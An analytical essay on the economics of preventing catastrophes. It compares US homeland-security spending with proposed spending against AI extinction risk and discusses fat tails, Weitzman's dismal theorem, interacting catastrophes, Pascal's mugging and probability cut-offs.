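Deaths make up most of the loss in a catastrophe, so the result depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a family would pay to save a particular person, which might be everything they own.

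In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The uncertainty in this value is small compared with the disagreements about how probable the threats are.

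People may pay more to avoid some kinds of death than others. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security that recommended valuing each life saved at about $7 million and suggested doubling that for risks that people dread and cannot control. The United States was spending about $100 billion a year against domestic terrorism. At $14 million per life, and counting only deaths, that spending would have to save about 7,000 people a year to justify its cost. Islamist terrorists had killed 19 people in the country since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Los Angeles police, with a budget of $1.3 billion, would need to save only about 185 people a year at $7 million each, in a city with some 300 murders a year and about as many road deaths.

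Governments have not consistently applied any single value for saving a life. In a list of US safety rules that Mueller and Stewart reproduce, a 1967 standard for car steering columns cost $140,000 per life saved, and a 1987 limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde cost more than $145 billion per life saved. Moving money from expensive rules to cheap ones would save more lives for the same total spending.

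### American homeland security after 2001

By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. That included $50 billion in federal security spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart calculated how many attacks the extra money would have to stop to be worthwhile.

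They had no measurement of how well the spending worked, so they made an assumption that favoured it. They supposed that the older security measures, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk of terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They took $100 million as a high estimate of the damage from a typical small attack, such as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The break-even point is then

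$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

For the new spending to justify its cost, more than four attacks a day would have to succeed if there were no security measures. The spending would prevent 750 of these attacks a year. If the attacks were larger, fewer would be needed to justify it.

| Loss per attack | Example | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square, had the bomb worked | 1,667 a year |
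| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | about 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear attack on a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear attack on Grand Central Terminal | 1 every 30 years |

The final row's rate of one nuclear attack every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year. If Cheney's 1% had been the yearly chance of a nuclear bomb going off in Manhattan, the extra spending would have been worth $22.5 billion a year, less than a third of its cost.

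The table treats each size of attack separately, but the same spending protects against all of them, so the benefits should be added together. The total still does not justify the spending. Suppose that without any security there would be ten $100 million attacks and one London-sized attack every year, another 11 September every ten years and a nuclear attack on Manhattan every 200 years. The new spending would then be worth about $23 billion a year. If the nuclear attack came every 50 years instead, the benefit would be about $57 billion a year, still below the cost, and most of it would come from protection against the nuclear attack.

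### Testing the 45%

Mueller and Stewart give reasons to think 45% is too generous. Governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first, just as engineers put up warning signs on a dangerous bend before they rebuild the road. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counter-terrorism for the New York police, thought the most important successes after 2001 came from capabilities that already existed. Passengers and crew stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with explosives in a shoe in 2001 and in underwear in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square.

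The exact share of risk removed hardly matters for small attacks, because even if the new spending had removed all the risk by itself, it would have needed to prevent 750 attacks a year, each costing $100 million, to break even. The share matters a great deal for nuclear attacks. Concrete barriers and airport scanners would do little to stop an atomic bomb, and if the spending removed only 5% of that risk, the yearly chance of a $5 trillion attack would have to be at least 30% for the spending to break even. Mueller and Stewart argue that people who fear nuclear terrorism should pay for measures aimed at it, such as tracking nuclear material and running sting operations against smugglers.

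Their assumption that old and new measures together removed 95% of the risk also implies that 5% of attacks would still succeed. At the break-even rate, that would be about 83 successful attacks a year, which people could have observed. But the worst attack in the United States between 2001 and their 2011 study was the shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, which killed 13 people.

Mueller and Stewart respond to the possible defense that the spending could have deterred nearly all attackers. Regulators commonly treat an annual risk of death of one in 100,000 as bordering on unacceptable, and they calculate that the number of Americans killed by terrorists would have to rise 35-fold to reach it. For the risk to be that high without the security measures, the measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year. The plots that investigators uncovered, many of them hopelessly amateurish,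 would have killed far fewer people even if all had succeeded. Preventing 3,000 deaths a year, valued at $14 million each, would still be worth only $42 billion a year.

Uncovered plots are weak evidence about deterrence because a terrorist who gives up early leaves no plot to uncover. A comparison between countries is more persuasive. Mueller and Stewart report that Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much as the United States in proportion to their size, and that Muslim extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. If American spending were preventing thousands of deaths a year, one would expect many more deaths in countries that spent less. The comparison is imperfect because terrorists may be more eager to attack the United States.

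Insurance premiums provide another estimate of the danger. In 2009 the typical premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of destruction below 1 in 30,000. But the federal government had promised to cover part of any very large loss, so the premium probably understates the risk.

### Costs and benefits outside the $75 billion

The $75 billion leaves out many costs. Businesses spent about $10 billion a year on their own security. Airport screening cost passengers about $10 billion in lost time and led some to drive instead, which added about $3 billion in road deaths. Security regulations reduced economic output by an estimated $30 billion, and terrorism insurance cost $4 billion. Including these costs raises the total to about $132 billion a year and the break-even point to more than 2,900 small attacks. Perhaps insurance premiums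 should not count in full, since they partly pay for damage, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion in 2009.

The formula also leaves out some benefits. Border guards stop smugglers, and emergency crews trained for terrorism can help after a flood. *Risk and decision-making for extreme events* (Stewart, 2023) adds these side benefits as a separate term, which is negative if a measure does more harm than good elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart calculate that even if only half the extra money went to counter-terrorism, it would still have to stop about one Times Square-type attack a day to justify the cost.

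A terrorist attack can also provoke a government into a ruinous response. If one attack set off a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, preventing it would be worth trillions of dollars, and the extra security would break even if it prevented roughly one such attack every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart accept the calculation but point out that not starting the war would be a much cheaper way to avoid this loss.

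The politicians who set the budget risk their careers if they cut security. The journalist James Fallows observed that nobody can prove a politician wrong for adding security, but one who cuts it will be blamed for any later attack. Mueller and Stewart respond with examples of leaders who reacted mildly and stayed in office. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election the next year. Airport officials have also relaxed some rules without much protest, though a 2013 attempt to let passengers carry more kinds of blade met more opposition. These examples show that officials have some freedom to resist pressure, but none followed an attack on the scale of 11 September. In any case, security spending should not be used to protect a minister's career, because the loss of that career does not harm the public.

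The result applies to the spending as a whole, so some parts of it may still be worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart thought that stronger cockpit doors might be worth their cost, but that air marshals were not. Protecting an ordinary office building would make sense only if an attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it was.

### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same kind of analysis to recommend enormous spending against the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts with the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic,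 when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

When the sums are this large, simple multiplication can mislead, because people who have already given up much of their income find each further dollar harder to spare. Jones therefore models a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety, knowing that there will be a single moment of danger some years from now. She has found the best division when one more dollar would do her equal good in either use. That condition gives

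s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income she spends on safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the extinction risk, δ, falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of her remaining life, v, is discounted because it lies in the future and is measured in multiples of her current consumption.

For a rough lower bound, Jones takes η as 0.01, δ as 1% and v as 180, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000. The result is

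0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or about $1,000 per American. An η of 0.01 sounds modest. It means that adding $1 billion to a $100 billion safety budget would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. But Jones does not derive it from any evidence about safety research. He says only that it seems plausible.

The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve showing how the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1% without spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, and the baseline excludes the value of future generations' lives. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

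| Assumption | Optimal share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the removable share of it ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk. The value of a life and the time until the danger also varied. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

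In 33.1% of the original runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. This happens when there is little risk to remove or when spending does little to remove it. In the baseline case, either making the spending five times less effective or lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% would bring the optimum to zero. The share of runs at zero depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is wasted.

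### A problem with the size of the answer

In a simple comparison, Jones's baseline optimum of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than the benefit it brings. It would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, by Jones's opening calculation.

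The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units. The model treats the ten years before the danger as one period and values a life at 180 periods of consumption, but the evidence supports 180 years of consumption, or 18 periods. With that correction, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The lower bound is still about $1,000 per person in total, but spread over ten years that is 0.18% of consumption a year instead of 1.8%. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

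A correction of this size does not show that spending on AI safety is wasteful. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that the right figure was far above current spending. Over ten years, 1% of GDP would cost each American about $8,500. This spending would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. If safety spending were three times as effective as he assumes, it would at least break even.

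Jones's baseline may well be too pessimistic about small budgets. On his curve, the first $1 billion is only slightly more effective than the hundredth, whereas Mueller and Stewart argued that the best measures usually come first. A few thousand researchers working on the most promising problems might reduce the risk far more per dollar than a programme that absorbed a large part of the economy. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. If spent once, that sum would be justified by a reduction of only about 0.003 percentage points in the chance of extinction. He also acknowledges in the slides that his opening calculation is incomplete without an estimate of how effective the spending would be.

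### The interests of people now alive

Jones's estimates are large even without counting future generations, and Shulman and Thornley make a more general argument for leaving them out in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and some want governments to prevent extinction mainly because extinction would stop vast numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which reflects what citizens would pay for their own safety, justifies spending much more than governments do now.

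Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the danger begins with the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. Each person's risk is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, so the average American's risk is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a road accident over the same decade.

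Several of these steps are open to dispute. Ord's figures are personal judgements and share the weaknesses of other estimates of unprecedented events. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an AI system might do that by taking control without killing 5 billion people. The calculation also assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, mostly through famine, although Shulman is less pessimistic about the effect on harvests than some of the cited research.

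The cost-benefit result depends less on the 1% than it seems to. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

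- The fall in each American's risk of death is 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit is $517 billion even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, the official central value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

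In this calculation, the 1.85% estimate serves only as an upper limit on the risk the package could remove. If it is right, the package must remove about a twentieth of the risk to achieve the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the package would have to remove more than half of it. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it, and they say a full defence would need more space. On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or one world in 1,600.

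They have stronger evidence for the pandemic measures, which make up about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost per year. That argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Their budget for AI safety and governance is at most $10 billion for the decade, about what Jones would spend in 12 days.

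### Why the answers differ

Counter-terrorism looks overfunded and AI safety underfunded largely because the losses they aim to prevent differ so much in size. Dividing a measure's cost by the loss gives how much the measure must lower the probability of the event to justify its cost. The table shows the results for spending of $75 billion a year, counting extinction as the loss of 330 million American lives valued at $10 million each.

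| Event | Loss | Reduction needed to justify $75 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small terrorist attack | $100 million | 750 fewer attacks a year |
| Another 11 September | $200 billion | 37.5 percentage points a year |
| Nuclear attack on Manhattan | $5 trillion | 1.5 percentage points a year |
| Human extinction | $3,300 trillion | 0.0023 percentage points a year |

A reduction of 0.0023 percentage points is about 1 in 44,000. With a loss that large, almost any noticeable effect on the risk would justify the money, even without counting people in other countries or later generations. Some philosophers put no upper limit on the loss from extinction, which creates further problems for the method.

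The probabilities also come from different kinds of evidence. Mueller and Stewart could use decades of records about how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. No such record exists for extinction caused by AI, so Jones and Ord have to rely on judgement, and the history of counter-terrorism shows how badly expert judgement can fail. Shortly after the attacks of 2001, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later recalled that every security expert expected dozens more attacks like those over many years. If even one such attack had happened each year, the $75 billion would have passed the test. By 2005 the FBI had not found a single true al-Qaeda cell in the United States.

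That failure is a reason to doubt confident experts, but it does not show that AI experts are wrong in the same direction. Even at the superforecasters' much lower median estimate of 0.38%, removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $125 billion to Americans, before discounting.

No one has measured how effective the spending is in either case. Mueller and Stewart's conclusion about ordinary attacks holds anyway, because the spending would fail the test even if it worked perfectly. Jones's conclusion does not hold without that measurement, because his model can recommend spending a large share of GDP or nothing at all, depending on the effect of safety spending. He had no data on that effect, so he chose a wide range of values for it.

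The size of the loss also magnifies any harm the spending does. A $10 billion AI safety programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 330,000. But if some of its research helped developers build dangerous systems sooner, and this raised the chance by the same amount, the programme would do $10 billion of damage on top of its cost. Nobody can currently measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it raises or lowers the risk.

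## When one extreme outcome dominates the calculation

The calculations so far have given each disaster a single loss. Real disasters vary in size, and a few that hardly ever happen can account for most of the average. Suppose the hypothetical threat still causes a $1 trillion loss in 99% of disasters, but in the other 1% it causes a loss of $100 trillion. The mean loss is then

0.99 × $1 trillion + 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1.99 trillion

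and the break-even probability of the $20 billion measure falls from 4% to about 2%. If the threat has a 1% chance of striking within ten years, the chance of a $100 trillion loss is only 1 in 10,000, yet it makes up half the expected loss. Experience would be slow to reveal it. An analyst with records of 50 such disasters would have a 60% chance of finding no $100 trillion loss among them, and she would then put the mean at $1 trillion.

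A loss distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Many familiar quantities have thin tails, including people's heights, which roughly follow the bell curve of a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, a value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021), and a value more than six above it occurs about once in a billion. In a fat tail, the probability falls much more slowly as values get larger. Deaths from terrorist attacks follow a power law, and the losses in the example would too if losses 100 times larger were always 100 times rarer.

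| Largest loss the analyst counts | Share of disasters that bad | Mean loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | all | $1 trillion | 4% |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100 | $1.99 trillion | 2.0% |
| $10,000 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $2.99 trillion | 1.3% |
| $1 million trillion | 1 in 1 million | $3.99 trillion | 1.0% |

Each row adds $1 trillion to the mean, and the pattern could continue indefinitely, so the analyst has to choose where to stop. At $10 million per life, everyone on Earth is worth about $80,000 trillion, so she could reasonably leave out the last row. But a third of the expected loss would then come from an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance within ten years, and she could not determine from any records whether the true chance was ten times higher or lower.

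### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that under certain assumptions a fat tail makes the value of protection infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. It starts from a parameter that nobody knows precisely. His example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He averaged the upper estimates of 22 studies and took them to imply a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. After allowing for gases from thawing permafrost, he guessed that a doubling had a 5% chance of causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures wildly uncertain, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

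Scientists could use a normal distribution if they knew exactly how widely the possible outcomes were spread. Because they have to infer the spread from limited evidence, they must average over all the spreads that the evidence allows, and the wider ones make extremes much more likely. The average is a fat-tailed curve called Student's t-distribution. The chance of an outcome five standard deviations worse than average is about 1 in 3.5 million with a known spread, but roughly 1 in 2,000 if scientists have to estimate the average and the spread from ten observations. More observations bring the two figures closer together, but the far tail stays fat after any finite number, because observations rarely include extreme events.

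The theorem also depends on how much people value extra consumption when they have very little. Economists often assume that the value of one extra unit, its marginal utility, is 1/C^α, where C is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. If α is 2, a person whose consumption falls by half values an extra unit four times as much, and a person whose consumption falls to a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. This value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

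The result depends on whether the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability of needing it shrinks. With α at 2, every tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times more. Suppose that, in the tail of the distribution, each doubling of the number of tenfold falls makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely. Between one tenfold fall and two, the value rises only by a factor of 100, so the probability shrinks faster. Between ten and twenty, the probability again falls by a factor of about 1,000, but the value rises by a factor of 10²⁰. With any tail of this kind, the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. People would then give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee a little more in the future, and would pay all their income to escape the risk.

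Weitzman thought the theorem mattered most where evidence is scarce and nothing limits the damage. It matters less for asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck in the past. It also matters less for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which makes it implausible that an artificial one would overrun the wild. He mentioned pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems as other possible candidates. He found climate change more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

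### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions. But he argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive for it to apply to many real problems. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

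His simplest objection is that the assumed value of consumption leads to absurd choices. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of reducing consumption to zero, and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay however small the chance is, even at one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. This is a good reason to treat the loss as finite, though it doesn't show how large the loss should be.

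Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail does not by itself make expected marginal utility infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption follows a power law with exponent *k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is infinite only if α is at least *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, he examined how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by at least 15% in 11% of these periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. Most of his estimates of *k* were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, α must be at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's observed aversion to risk.

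That evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated *k* at 2.36, so an α of about 3.4 would be enough. Economists commonly use values that high. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) puts the usual range in finance and macroeconomics at 2 to 5 or even higher. Also, the countries in the data could trade with neighbours and receive aid from them, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed. Extrapolating from their history to a global catastrophe has the same weakness as extrapolating from the record of terrorist attacks to human extinction.

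Nordhaus argued that scientists can put an upper limit on climate sensitivity. He used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to estimate a limit of about 11°C, and suggested ignoring values above about 12°C. He also objected to averaging the upper estimates of the 22 studies, because independent studies of the same quantity should narrow its range. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models rather than repeated measurements. Weitzman had already pointed out that an upper limit on temperature does not put a useful limit on harm, because nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do to human welfare.

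Perhaps the most useful objection for someone choosing a protective measure is that the dismal theorem puts a value on eliminating the risk entirely, which no real measure does. Nordhaus observed that if the worst asteroids are impossible to deflect, they make no difference to how much the world should spend on deflection. The same reasoning applies to the $20 billion measure, whose break-even probability of 2% assumes that it halves the chance of $100 trillion disasters as well as $1 trillion ones. If it has no effect on the larger disasters, its break-even probability goes back to 4%, however large they are.

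### Choosing the worst possible loss

The usual way to avoid an infinite answer is to set a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman did this himself. He assumed that consumption could not fall below some minimum, and calculated the minimum from a number λ that works like the value of a statistical life. It expresses what the survival of civilisation is worth to each person, in multiples of yearly consumption. With α at 2, the share of consumption that people would pay to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe is

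*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

This share is always below 100%, so the infinity has gone. For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%, the results are as follows.

| Value of survival (λ) | Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Share of a year's consumption people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life give a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought that the survival of civilisation was presumably worth much more, and that nobody could know λ to better than a factor of about ten. An error of that size can change the payment from a third of a year's consumption to five-sixths of it.

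Weitzman therefore replied to Nordhaus that removing the infinity doesn't remove the problem. An economist can cap the loss, cut off the tail or change the utility function, but the recommended spending then depends on obscure details of how she does it. Once marginal utility has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Weitzman still wanted economists to do the calculations, with many assumptions about the extremes, and to be open with politicians about how much the answers vary. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies, and Weitzman's view on this was similar.

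The dismal theorem does not support unlimited spending, but it does show that the choice of worst case needs as much scrutiny as the choice of probability. An analyst who reports only that a measure breaks even at a probability of 2% hides the assumption that losses cannot exceed $100 trillion.

### Several catastrophes at once

A society that faces one enormous danger usually faces others too. Martin and Pindyck found that assessing them separately can be a mistake. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and then. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would be willing to give up 40% to prevent one of the catastrophes, but preventing both is worse than preventing only one.

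| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/C for the two dates, so a figure closer to zero is better. Paying to prevent the first catastrophe leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts them more. They would give up only another 33% to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. Since the catastrophes are identical, it doesn't matter which one society prevents.

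Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. If only one of the two catastrophes were possible, people would pay 33% to prevent it. If both were possible, they would pay 40% to prevent that same one, because they would expect to be poorer and would miss the lost consumption more. An analyst who ignored other dangers could therefore undervalue a single project while overvaluing a programme of several.

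Small catastrophes can interact in the same way if there are enough of them. Suppose people would give up 2% of their consumption forever to prevent each of many small catastrophes, and preventing each one costs 1.5%. With α at 2, society should prevent only 17, at a total cost of about 23% of consumption. With α at 4, it should prevent only six. Martin and Pindyck summarise the reason as "benefits add, costs multiply". If *w* is the share people would pay to prevent a catastrophe and τ is the share it costs, then with α at 2 the best set of projects is the one that maximises

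(1 + the sum of *w*/(1 − *w*)) / (the product of 1/(1 − τ))

Preventing 50 such catastrophes would make society worse off than preventing none, although each of the 50 projects looks worthwhile alone.

Starting with the most worthwhile project and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, and preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best choice is to prevent the second and third and accept the first. To find the best combination, a government may have to compare every possible set of projects. It can at least discard any project that costs more than people would pay for it alone, because adding other projects never makes it worthwhile.

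These effects are small for most of the budgets in the previous section. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $40 billion a year, a small fraction of 1% of American output, and would hardly change what the country can afford to spend on other threats. The effects are larger for Jones's original recommendation of 15.8% of GDP. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war each justified a programme of that size, the three together would take about 40% of GDP, and separate cost-benefit tests would be a poor guide to whether the country should pay for all of them.

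### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles an older puzzle. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. Belief requires a finite sacrifice, while the possible reward is infinite, so even a very small chance of the reward outweighs the sacrifice. But the argument works equally well for rival religions, and for a god who rewards only doubters. If every option has an infinite expected value, multiplying probabilities by rewards cannot show which to choose.

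Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2007, raises a similar problem with finite numbers. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands $100 and threatens to use magic powers to do $1 million trillion of damage if he doesn't get it. His victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. The expected loss from refusing is then $1,000, so the victim should apparently pay. If the victim lowers his estimate, the stranger can make a bigger threat.

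The victim can reply that bigger threats deserve less belief. If a threat ten times larger is always less than a tenth as believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. As in the dismal theorem, the result depends on how fast the probability shrinks compared with how fast the harm grows. The victim can also point out that paying might cause the disaster just as easily as refusing. Or he can put a limit on how bad any outcome could be, but then his decision depends on the limit.

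A precaution can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. People fasten their seat belts even though the chance of dying on a typical car journey is well below one in a million. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction caused by AI, 0.38%, is about 1 in 260, which is far higher than the probabilities in the mugger's case. But the value of a protective measure depends on the chance that it prevents the disaster, which can be far smaller. By the calculation in the previous section, a $10 billion AI safety programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 1 in 330,000. The chance that a seat belt prevents a death on a given journey is similarly small, but researchers can compare what happened to belted and unbelted passengers in many thousands of crashes, while the mugger's victim has only the mugger's word. The evidence for a safety programme falls between these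 two, and the case for it is stronger if its supporters can explain how the work would prevent a disaster and test some of the steps.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day. He observed that such men do not worry about that risk. Some regulators also set cut-offs for small risks. A cut-off deals with the mugger, and it saves officials from investigating every wild story.

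A cut-off can also discard a large part of a real danger. In the example at the start of this section, the $100 trillion loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within ten years. A cut-off slightly below 1 in 10,000 leaves the break-even probability at 2%. Moving it slightly above 1 in 10,000 removes half the expected loss and returns the break-even probability to 4%, even though the danger is unchanged.

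The main difficulty is that anyone can split a large risk into parts that all fall below the cut-off. A threat with a 1% chance of striking within ten years has about a 1 in 365,000 chance of striking on any given day. An official who applied Buffon's cut-off one day at a time would never protect against it. She could also divide the risk by source and dismiss each of the 10,000 people in the earlier example, even though their one-in-a-million chances add up to about 1%. She could even split a single event by describing it in more detail, since an attack on a particular port in a particular week is much less likely than an attack somewhere within ten years.

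The official can avoid some of these mistakes by adding the parts together before she applies the cut-off. But she then has to decide which parts belong together. A danger that is negligible over a year may not be over a century, and a particular engineered virus may fall below the cut-off while engineered viruses as a group do not. If she adds up every route to catastrophe, the total will probably be above any cut-off, which would then exclude nothing.

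A more careful version of the rule ranks the possible outcomes of a decision from best to worst and ignores only the worst ones, up to a fixed total probability such as 1 in 10,000. Describing an outcome in more detail no longer causes it to be ignored, because the total probability ignored stays the same. But the rule still fails when many people make separate decisions. If 1,000 officials each ignore a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, together they ignore an almost 10% chance of at least one such loss.

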